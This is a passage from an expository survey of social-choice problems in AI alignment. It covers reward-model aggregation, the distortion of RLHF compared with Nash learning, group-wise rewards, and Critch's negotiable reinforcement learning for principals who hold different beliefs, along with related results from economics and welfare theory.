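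In their counterexample, two groups have opposite views about three main answers, and each answer has a near-copy. The copy of one answer, c, has slightly less of one feature and slightly more of another. Everyone prefers the copy to c, the majority because they care a great deal about the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. When the model fits both groups' views on the main answers, it gives the first feature a positive weight and the second too little weight to compensate. It therefore ranks c above the copy, and a language model trained on these rewards could learn to give an answer that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

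Changing the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong predictions, won't fix this. The proof covers the usual convex loss functions, including the one used to fit the Bradley-Terry model. The same methods also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can. Penalising the model only when it disagrees with a majority restores this condition, but the model can still overrule a unanimous preference.

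Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both conditions. It scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring answer that some weighted sum of features could put there. The rule never reverses a unanimous preference. A computer can find the ranking efficiently, but they stress that their results are theoretical and they did not try to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that handles synthetic and real preference data. The algorithm's rankings violated the two conditions less often than those of a Bradley-Terry model with the same kind of reward.

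These results are a good reason to check reward models for unanimous preferences they have reversed, but they don't show how often such reversals occur in practice. Developers who train the whole network can change the features as well as the weights, which may avoid the problem. A flexible enough model ranks options as the Borda count does, which preserves unanimous preferences but can still put B first when a majority prefers A.

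### How much average utility can training lose?

A method's *distortion* measures its worst-case loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divide the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

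Each user's utilities are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, and each user is assumed to choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number β multiplies the difference in utility between two answers, so a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 4.6, a user picks an answer with utility 0 over an answer with utility 1 about 1% of the time.

The inconsistency is useful because people waver more between answers they value similarly. In the opening example, if we scale 10 units down to 1, the sixty people who slightly prefer A choose it 61% of the time, while the forty who strongly prefer B choose it 99% of the time. B then wins about 63% of the pooled comparisons, which agrees with the sum.

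However, choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. B's supporters care ten times as much as A's, but their choices are only about 4.3 times as far from an even split. If 85 people prefer A and 15 prefer B, B still has the higher total, 150 to 85, but A wins about 52% of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can fully correct for this if each user makes only one comparison. With many possible answers, the distortion of any method is at least

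(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. This is close to β/2 when β is large.

They compare reward models with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which sets up a game between two policies. Each policy proposes an answer, and the one that people prefer more often scores higher. Training looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, which may be a lottery. If Alice, Bob and Bob's sister used it for their three plans, it would choose each plan a third of the time.

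| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | at least about β for large β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Lower limit for any method, with one comparison per user | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The bounds for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

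Nash learning does well because its policy at least ties with the policy that has the highest average utility. Tied policies can differ in average utility only because the curve relating utility to choice is not straight. The ratio between their averages is at most the curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope between 0 and 1. For β = 4.6, this is about 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. For RLHF with a free policy, the upper bound on the ratio is the square of this number, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the best average utility.

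The exponential loss occurs in a case with three answers. Most comparisons involve answer c, but the starting model almost never produces c, and the policy must stay close to it. The choice is therefore between a and b, whose rewards come mainly from comparisons with c. A tiny minority loves b, so b wins slightly more of these comparisons and gets the higher reward. As a result, training favors b, even though the large majority mildly likes a and gets nothing from b. If developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any given β.

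This is weaker evidence against ordinary RLHF than it may appear. In the standard process, as described in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the starting model generates the answers that annotators compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. But their results favour Nash learning when developers reuse comparisons of answers that their own model would rarely give.

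All the bounds also assume the same β for everyone. An annotator who clicks carelessly therefore looks like one who hardly cares about the outcome, so the assumption determines how people's utilities are compared. One group can also lose a lot even when the average is high. A follow-up, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), studies this problem.

### Learning a separate reward for each group

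Chakraborty and colleagues fit separate reward models to groups of annotators instead of pooling all the comparisons. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. It then applies the egalitarian rule to the groups, training the language model by repeatedly improving its result for whichever group is worst off. The algorithm requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which pooled data lack.

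In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced short, positive ones.

In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% and 42%, so it did worse than guessing for the minority.

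Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. On one dataset, their method won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, while RLHF with a ten-to-one majority won 55% and 45%. But the new method appears to have learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with RLHF on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. That makes its advantage much smaller, and the tests used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The results show that the method can protect a minority when the groups are distinct, but real annotators may not divide so neatly.

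Finding the worst-off group also requires comparable scales. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change any prediction of the Bradley-Terry model, but it makes the group look better off. Even with comparable scales, protecting the worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. In the example with sixty and forty people, suppose the answer that each person likes less is worth 0 to them. The egalitarian rule chooses A with probability 10/11, giving everyone an expected utility of about 0.91. The total is about 91, compared with 400 if the system always chooses B.

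The Nash product, which multiplies all 100 people's expected utilities, gives a different compromise. Maximising it means choosing A 60% of the time, for a total expected utility of 196. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) study training with several learned rewards, which they combine using social-choice rules. These include the Nash product and *leximin*, which maximises the smallest utility and then uses the next smallest to break ties.

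*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for Pareto-efficient policies, but someone still has to choose among them.

Asking people better questions might also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) criticise the reliance on comparisons between two answers in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, and argue that developers need *ternary preferences*, which compare three. Asking each person for more than one judgement can reveal patterns that disappear in pooled data. For example, it can help distinguish a student who consistently favours financial advice from one who chose it once by accident.

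### Voting over policies

A robot has infinitely many possible policies, so people can't rank them one by one. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) solves this by measuring volumes. It describes each policy by how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and a person's score for a policy can be the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies they like less. If Alice prefers a policy to 90% of the others by volume, it scores 0.9 for her.

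Several voting rules use these shares. The Borda count adds up everyone's scores, and approval voting lets each person approve a certain share of the policies. The *proportional veto core* lets a group block policies in proportion to its size, and the goal of *quantile fairness* is a policy that everyone ranks high enough. Multiplying Alice's rewards by ten doesn't change the outcome, because her ranking of the policies stays the same.

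The volumes depend on how the designers describe the robot's actions. Suppose the robot divides its time between a chore for Alice and a chore for Bob, and each of them cares only about their own. For each of them, an equal split is better than half of all policies. If the designers list two almost identical versions of Bob's chore, an equal split between Alice and Bob is better than 75% of policies for Alice but only 25% for Bob. To give them equal scores, the robot would have to spend about 71% of its time on Bob's chore. This is the problem of near-copies again, so designers need a reason for their list of actions that does not depend on who benefits.

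### Is alignment a voting problem?

In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that social choice should guide AI alignment when human feedback is diverse. The link between reward models and the Borda count supports their argument, because developers who pool comparisons are already using a voting rule, whether or not they chose it. Voting theory also gives developers clear conditions for comparing methods before building them. Ge and colleagues add that fitting a single reward makes sense if annotators are all estimating the same truth, but not if they have legitimate differences in values.

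Choosing a voting rule does not settle who should vote. The Pell Grant information lost because most of the chatbot's customers had high incomes, and a better voting rule would not help students who were never asked. Many disagreements don't require a vote. The chatbot could ask each student whether they need financial help and answer accordingly. A collective decision is harder to avoid for rules that apply to every user, such as which requests the system refuses.

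People can also change their minds when they hear each other's reasons, which a vote on fixed preferences leaves out. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a language model by having two copies with opposing personas discuss 1,100 moral and practical dilemmas. The model became considerably better at resolving conflicts, and its general language abilities did not decline. However, another language model judged the results by a standard the researchers had chosen in advance, and no real people took part. The method may help people find compromises, but someone still has to decide whose standard counts.

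Voting is also a poor way to settle facts. If annotators disagree about whether a drug is safe, a pharmacist's judgement should count for more than a layperson's because it is better evidence of the truth. Expertise doesn't give anyone a stronger claim when the disagreement is about how blunt a chatbot should be. A comparison between two answers records only which one the annotator chose, so developers can't tell from it whether annotators disagree about facts or preferences.

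## What happens to the weights when the principals hold different beliefs?

Until now Alice and Bob have wanted different things but agreed on the probabilities. Suppose they also disagree about a fact. The cake is in a closed box, and Alice is 90% sure it is red while Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, so a whole cake is still worth 30 to whoever gets it and half is worth 20. Each knows what the other believes but still holds their own view. The robot will open the box and then divide the cake.

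In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it is green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If the robot's policy is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to half a cake for certain. They could not both prefer it if they shared one set of probabilities, because their expected utilities from the policy would then add up to 30, whatever those probabilities were, while cutting the cake in half gives a total of 40.

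The policy is a bet on the cake's colour, which Critch and Russell compare with a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect any other decision the two people make, but it matters to whoever has to hand over the money. Likewise, the colour matters to the robot even though neither of its owners cares about it.

### Why no fixed weighting gives both people 27

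Suppose the robot opens the box, works out what each person can now expect from each option, and maximises r times Alice's expected utility plus 1 − r times Bob's, with r set in advance. The colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so whether the cake is red or green, the robot's choice changes at the same weights as before, 1/3 and 2/3. Critch and Russell go through the possible values of r:

- If r is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each person expects 20.
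- If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake and Bob expects 0. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets it and Alice expects 0.
- If r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything ties with cutting the cake in half. The robot can break the tie however it likes, but Bob never gets more than half, so he expects at most 20. If r is exactly 1/3, Alice expects at most 20.

In every case, at least one person expects 20 or less, so no value of r gives them both 27. The colour can affect this robot's decision only when options tie. With r at 1/3, for example, the robot could cut a red cake in half and give a green one to Bob. By their own probabilities, Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. This policy is efficient, but it is a different compromise from the bet.

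### How a fixed sum produces changing weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that an efficient robot follows instead. The proof starts before the robot opens the box, when every policy has an expected utility for Alice, calculated with her probabilities, and one for Bob, calculated with his. If the robot may use lotteries, the supporting-weights argument applies as before, since it never required the two people to use the same probabilities. Every efficient policy π maximises

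w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Here U₁ is Alice's utility, E₁ is an expectation by her probabilities, and U₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. Critch's definition requires only weak efficiency, so either weight may be zero.

To find out what such a policy does at each step, Critch writes each person's view as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and sees only part of its environment. Alice's POMDP contains her utility function and her probabilities for how the world responds to the robot's actions and for what the robot will observe. Bob's can differ in all of these. The two models need to share only the robot's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps.

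The weighted sum above equals a policy's expected score in an imaginary problem that begins with a coin toss the robot never sees. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function gives the score. With probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and his utility function gives the score. A policy is therefore efficient for Alice and Bob if it is the best policy for this problem. The problem has one set of probabilities and one utility function, so the robot can use ordinary decision theory to choose how to act.

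The robot's observations are evidence about the coin. Let P₁(o) be the probability that Alice's model gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given the actions it took, and let P₂(o) be the same for Bob's model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose Alice is now

w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)).

The robot's best action maximises the average of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with these updated probabilities as weights. The denominator is the same for every action, so the robot can ignore it and choose the action a with the highest value of

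w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Both expectations assume that the robot keeps following the policy afterwards. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule at every step, for some pair of starting weights, is efficient in the weak sense. Critch adds that the results extend to any number of principals.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is above the 2/3 at which she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob has 90%.

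The robot maximises the same ex ante sum throughout, with the starting weights w₁ and w₂ fixed. The only weights that change are those on what each person can still expect. When Alice and Bob make the agreement, Alice cares a lot about what happens if the cake is red, because she thinks it probably is, and Bob cares much less about that case. So a robot that favours Alice on seeing a red cake is carrying out the original compromise.

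The starting weights still matter, as the rule's results for the cake show:

| Starting weight on Alice | Red cake | Green cake | Expected utilities (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | all to Bob | all to Bob | (0, 30) |
| 5% to 18% | half each | all to Bob | (18, 29) |
| 18% to 82% | all to Alice | all to Bob | (27, 27) |
| 82% to 95% | all to Alice | half each | (29, 18) |
| above 95% | all to Alice | all to Alice | (30, 0) |

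The even split is missing from the table because it is no longer efficient.

### Whose beliefs the robot uses

The formula requires the robot to judge Alice's prospects by Alice's probabilities and Bob's prospects by Bob's. A more obvious design would average their beliefs and use the result for both. In the cake example, the average is a 50% chance of each colour, so that robot would value the bet at only 15 for each person. It would cut the cake in half, although both people would prefer the bet.

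If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, P₁(o) always equals P₂(o) and the factor cancels out. The robot then maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with the same weights throughout. This is Harsanyi's rule, which Critch and Russell derive as a special case. The weights also stay the same if Alice and Bob disagree only about things that the robot's observations can't reveal. For example, they might agree about everything the robot will see but disagree about whether a house plant will survive after the robot's last day of work. Each person's probabilities still affect how the robot values their prospects, but they don't change the weights.

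Each person's weight changes according to how well they predicted the robot's observations, which may differ from the facts behind them. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a later version of the example, in which Alice expects the cake to look red to the robot's sensors and Bob expects it to look green. If a faulty camera makes every cake look red, Alice wins even when the cake is green.

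The hidden coin is only a device for the proof, but the robot behaves as though it were learning from observation whose utility function is correct. Alice and Bob's utility functions don't change. Critch calls the coin a fiction that links a question about what is true to one about what ought to be done. He suggests that people who feel they can settle moral questions by observing the world may be combining several outlooks in this way without realising it. That is speculation about psychology, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

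### How strong does the disagreement have to be?

Suppose Alice's confidence in red and Bob's confidence in green are both p. The bet is worth 30p to each of them, so it beats half a cake only if p is above 2/3. If the weights start equal, a red cake leaves Alice with a weight of p, and she gets the whole cake only if p is above the same 2/3 threshold. At 60% confidence, the bet is worth only 18 to each, so the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour.

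Weaker disagreements can still matter when the starting weights are unequal. Suppose both are 60% confident and Alice starts with a weight of 60%. A red cake raises her weight to 69%, so she gets all of it. A green cake lowers her weight to 50%, so the robot cuts it in half. By their own probabilities, this policy is worth 26 to Alice and 12 to Bob. A lottery that ignored the colour and gave Alice the same 26 would give Bob 8.

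Small disagreements also add up over time. Suppose the robot brings home a new cake every day. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, and both think the colours on different days are independent. Their weights start equal. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on how many more red cakes than green there have been, including today's.

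| Red cakes minus green cakes | Alice's weight : Bob's | Alice's share of the weight | Today's cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% | half each |
| 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 60% | half each |
| 2 | 2.25 : 1 | 69% | all to Alice |
| 3 | 3.38 : 1 | 77% | all to Alice |

The robot therefore cuts the first cake in half whatever its colour. If the first two cakes are both red, Alice gets all of the second. If the third is then green, the robot cuts it in half. Before the first day, each person values the second day's cake at 20.4, slightly more than they value a guaranteed half. They value the tenth day's cake at about 23.0, because each expects the evidence to have proved them right by then. Both therefore expect to gain more from a longer agreement, although only one of them can win the bet.

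### What Alice and Bob must know about each other

The theorem assumes that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy and of each other's beliefs when they create the system. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. It means that Alice has already heard that Bob is 90% sure of green, has taken that into account, and is still 90% sure of red.

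This is unrealistic if Bob may have looked inside the box. His confidence would then be evidence, and Alice should change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but he leaves open how the trade would work. Each person could state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and the two functions could then be used to look for a stable pair of beliefs. There may be several such pairs, with no obvious way to choose between them.

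Discussion probably won't resolve every disagreement. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Critch's result, points out that AI developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how hard it is to align an AI system with human values. Two laboratories with the same published evidence might still disagree about this when they negotiate over a joint system. A policy that gives each side what it wants in the circumstances it considers likely could be easier to accept than a simple compromise between their goals.

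The theorem doesn't determine which starting weights they should choose or account for what each side could get without an agreement. It also leaves part of the choice open when options tie. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11 (about 82%), then (27, 27), (29, 18) and every lottery between them are equally good by the robot's standard. But if Bob could get 20 on his own, he would reject some of those lotteries. Critch proposes adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier is curved and each pair of weights has a single best point.

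Designers would also have to find out what the principals believe. Critch lists this as an open problem, along with giving them a reason to report their beliefs honestly.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows the rule. They adapted FrozenLake, a simple environment from OpenAI's Gym software in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid towards a goal. Their version had two kinds of goal, one for each principal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it had not chosen.

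The agent could always see where it was. The only thing hidden from it was which principal's model was true, which the imaginary coin decides. The researchers computed its policy with *point-based value iteration*, which works out good actions for a sample of possible belief states, in this case 331, instead of for all of them.

In one run, the ice was not slippery. The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right-hand corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success was slightly better evidence for Principal 1's beliefs. It multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. By frame 9, eight successful moves in a row had multiplied the ratio by about 6, and the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1.

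In the other run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation can raise a weight of zero. If Principal 1 had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have divided the ratio of the weights by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have made up for it. Anyone negotiating over such a system therefore has a strong reason not to claim certainty about anything.

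Desai and colleagues also measured how the losing principal's expected reward changed over time, since a party that expects nothing more from the system may want to leave the agreement. At each point along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations of what the agent would do next if the losing principal's model were true, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2. In the second run, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed as soon as the agent slipped.

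The experiment shows that an approximate planning method can reproduce the behaviour the theorem requires, at least on a small grid, but it is very weak evidence that the rule would be useful in practice. The researchers wrote the principals' beliefs into the program, no people took part, and the paper reports no comparison with an agent that used fixed weights. In the first run, the principals also disagreed about only one number, the chance of slipping, and every move provided evidence about it.

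Nobody appears to have published a test of the rule on a larger problem since. Later work on combining people's objectives often avoids the issue. Alamdari and colleagues, for example, allow people's reward functions to reflect different subjective beliefs, but assume that everyone shares a model of how the robot's actions change the world. One likely obstacle is that the rule requires each principal to give a probability for everything the system observes. This is easy for moves on a grid, but hardly anyone could do it for the images from a household robot's camera, let alone for a language model's conversations.

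### The same rule in economics

Economists had already found the same pattern. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that when people with different beliefs share an economy's output efficiently, a person's beliefs and discount factor alone determine whether that person goes on consuming in the long run or ends up with almost nothing. If people are equally patient, those with less accurate beliefs end up with almost nothing.

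QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, works through a simple version. Two people divide one unit of a good in every period, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they consume. A planner gives the first person's expected utility a weight of λ and the second person's a weight of 1 − λ. Suppose that after some history the planner moves a tiny amount from the second person to the first. The weighted sum rises by λP₁/c₁ and falls by (1 − λ)P₂/c₂ for each unit moved, where c₁ and c₂ are their amounts and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they gave to that history. At the best division the gain and the loss are equal, so

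c₁/c₂ = λP₁ / ((1 − λ)P₂).

This is the robot's rule. Each person's share of the good equals their updated weight, which is also the probability that a Bayesian observer with prior λ would give to that person's model. The cake switches suddenly from one person to the other when a weight passes 2/3, but here the shares change gradually. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility and the robot could cut the daily cakes in any proportion, Alice would get 60% of the cake when the red cakes were one ahead and 69% when they were two ahead.

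With other utility functions the shares follow a different curve, but they still depend on the same ratio of probabilities. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, explain that the ratio of two people's marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more consumption) must follow the ratio of the probabilities they gave to events. They also show that a planner needs to track only that ratio, the current state and what each person now believes, rather than the whole history. A shared robot can therefore keep one running number for each pair of principals instead of the whole record of who predicted what.

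In the economic models, the weights also shift toward the person whose beliefs are closer to the truth. In QuantEcon's simulations, when one person's beliefs were exactly right, that person had practically everything after 100 periods. When neither was right, the one with the more accurate beliefs still moved ahead, with an average share of 92% after 100 periods in one example. Closeness to the truth is measured by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average gap between the logarithm of an event's true probability and the logarithm of the probability that the person gave it.

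If the two people are equally wrong, neither permanently ends up with everything. In another of QuantEcon's examples, the shares kept swinging back and forth, and after 2,000 periods one person had more than 95% of the good in about 96% of the simulations. Similarly, if exactly half of the daily cakes were red in the long run, the robot would give Alice the whole cake for long stretches and then do the same for Bob, even though neither forecast better than the other.

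All of these people keep their original models however often they are wrong. If they learn instead, the ratio can settle down. QuantEcon simulated two people who considered the same two models but initially gave the true one probabilities of 30% and 70%. Both came to believe the true model, and their shares of the good settled at 30% and 70%. Beker and Espino prove more generally that the ratio converges if everyone knows what kind of process generates the data and has not ruled out the truth. But the early difference in beliefs has a permanent effect. With the original cake utilities, a weight of 70% is enough to get the whole cake, so the robot would keep giving one person everything every day, long after the two agreed about the odds.

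Greater patience can also outweigh more accurate beliefs. In QuantEcon's example, the person with more accurate beliefs still ends up with nothing if their discount factor is less than about 0.81 times the other person's, because the more patient person saves more.

Competitive markets produce the same allocations without a planner if people can trade claims on every possible event in advance and somebody enforces the contracts. The starting weights then depend on what each person owns. Blume and Easley find that without a complete set of markets, the trader with more accurate beliefs may not win. For the events it can observe and the goods it controls, a shared AI that follows the rule substitutes for the missing markets. That isn't necessarily an advantage. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) examines when it is better to restrict trade between people whose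 beliefs differ.

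## Should a shared AI favour the principal who predicts better?

A robot that follows Critch's rule gives more to whoever predicted its observations better. Guessing the colour of a cake correctly doesn't make anyone more deserving of the cake, so the rule can only be justified by the agreement Alice and Bob made beforehand.

### The case for settling the bet

When Alice and Bob made the agreement, each knew what the other believed, and each expected 27 from the bet and 20 from an even split. Nobody forced or misled them. A designer who builds in the even split anyway denies the owners a bet they both want.

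Critch and Russell add that parties have less reason to choose a shared system over separate ones if its policy ignores their different beliefs. Parties that instead race to build their own systems have less time to make them safe.

Suppose two laboratories disagree about which of two designs will work, and each is 90% sure of its own. The prize is worth 30. If they race, the one with the working design gets 26, which is the prize less a racing cost of 4, and the other gets nothing. Each laboratory values the race at 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, so both will turn down a shared system that guarantees them 20 each. But both will accept one that gives the whole prize to whichever laboratory is right, because each values that at 0.9 × 30 = 27.

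### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice wants the cake bet because she expects a red cake, and Bob wants it because he expects a green one. The bet is worth 30 in total, and the even split is worth 40. If Alice and Bob agreed on the probability of red, the bet could not be better than the even split for both of them, because Alice gains only if that probability is above 2/3 and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

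Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreements carry no moral weight. He calls it *spurious unanimity* when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group hopes the bridge will end the country's old way of life, while the other expects it to bring a few conveniences and leave that way of life intact. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge if the people agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a case for the bridge, because anyone who decides for others needs reasons, and here the people's reasons conflict.

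*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example with higher stakes. Two gentlemen may fight a duel at dawn, and either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both put their own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel, although their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

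This problem comes from differences in belief, not in taste. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) compare two trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, which Ann gives a probability of 2/3 and Bill 1/3. The algebra is the same in both trades, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while nobody can be mistaken about liking apples.

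The oil bet only moves money from one person to the other, but the cake bet also wastes value, because half a cake each is worth more in total than a whole cake for one person. Alice and Bob could avoid this waste by cutting the cake in half and betting on its colour with their own money.

Even a small difference in beliefs can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 55%, and both expect a spinner to land on blue seven times out of eight. The probability of a red cake and a blue spin is then 52.5% for Alice and about 48% for Bob, so both would rather give the whole cake to Alice in that case and to Bob otherwise than do the reverse. Mongin shows that people can always construct such bets if their beliefs differ at all, they have opposite preferences over some pair of outcomes, and the set of events is rich enough.

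He concludes that the observer has no reason to endorse the bridge or to oppose it, so he isn't arguing for a ban on betting. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place. The objection is weaker for a household robot, since Alice and Bob are using their own property and don't need anyone's endorsement. It is stronger if a shared AI's bets also affect people who never agreed to them.

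### Can the robot have one belief and one utility function?

An alternative is to combine everyone's beliefs into a single probability for each event, and everyone's utilities into a single utility function, for the robot to use. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves a limit on such procedures. If the group must accept any belief that all its members share, and must choose efficiently, then the rule for combining beliefs has to be dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities.

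Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 about an observer who maximises expected utility. If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, an observer who respects every unanimous strict preference must copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and no observer can satisfy strong Pareto.

In the cake example, the robot could promise Alice either a present worth 1 to her that she gets only if the cake is red, or one worth 9 that she gets only if it is green. Alice is 90% confident that the cake is red, so she is indifferent between them (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). Neither present affects Bob, so he is indifferent too, and Pareto indifference requires the robot to be indifferent as well. If the robot gives Alice's utility any weight, its own probability of red must therefore be 90%. The same argument with presents for Bob, who is 10% confident in red, requires it to be 10%. The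 robot can avoid the contradiction only by giving one of them no weight.

Critch's rule avoids this problem by letting the weight on each person's utility depend on the colour of the cake. With equal starting weights, the robot acts as if red and green were equally likely, but counts Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's when the cake is red, and the reverse when it is green. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe the general drawback of respecting all unanimous preferences, which is that the group's decisions no longer fit the standard model of a single agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function.

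### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

According to Mongin, most writers would rather weaken the Pareto condition than give up the observer's rationality. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone else is, but only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of both. They prove that a robot meeting this *restricted Pareto condition* must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Its probabilities must also be a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights.

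A condition about shared beliefs also determines what the robot does with conflicting ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both give some event a probability of one half. Betting on it and betting against it are then equally good for each of them, so the robot must also be indifferent and therefore give the event a probability of one half. The proof extends this step to all other events, including those that people disagree about.

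The repair keeps the robot coherent and lets everyone influence it, but the robot may reject something that both principals want. For example, it turns down the cake bet when it averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

Averaging also gives inconsistent results when evidence arrives, because the answer depends on whether the robot averages before or after updating. Suppose its camera reports red for 60% of red cakes and 20% of green ones, and it reports red for this cake. Alice's probability that the cake is red rises from 90% to about 96%, and Bob's rises from 10% to 25%, so the new average is about 61%. But if the robot averages first, which gives 50%, and then updates, it gets 75%.

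*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) solves this by combining beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly. In the camera example, with equal weights, the geometric method multiplies Alice's odds by Bob's and takes the square root. It gives 75% whether the robot combines the beliefs before or after the camera's report. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, only rules of this type let a group both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

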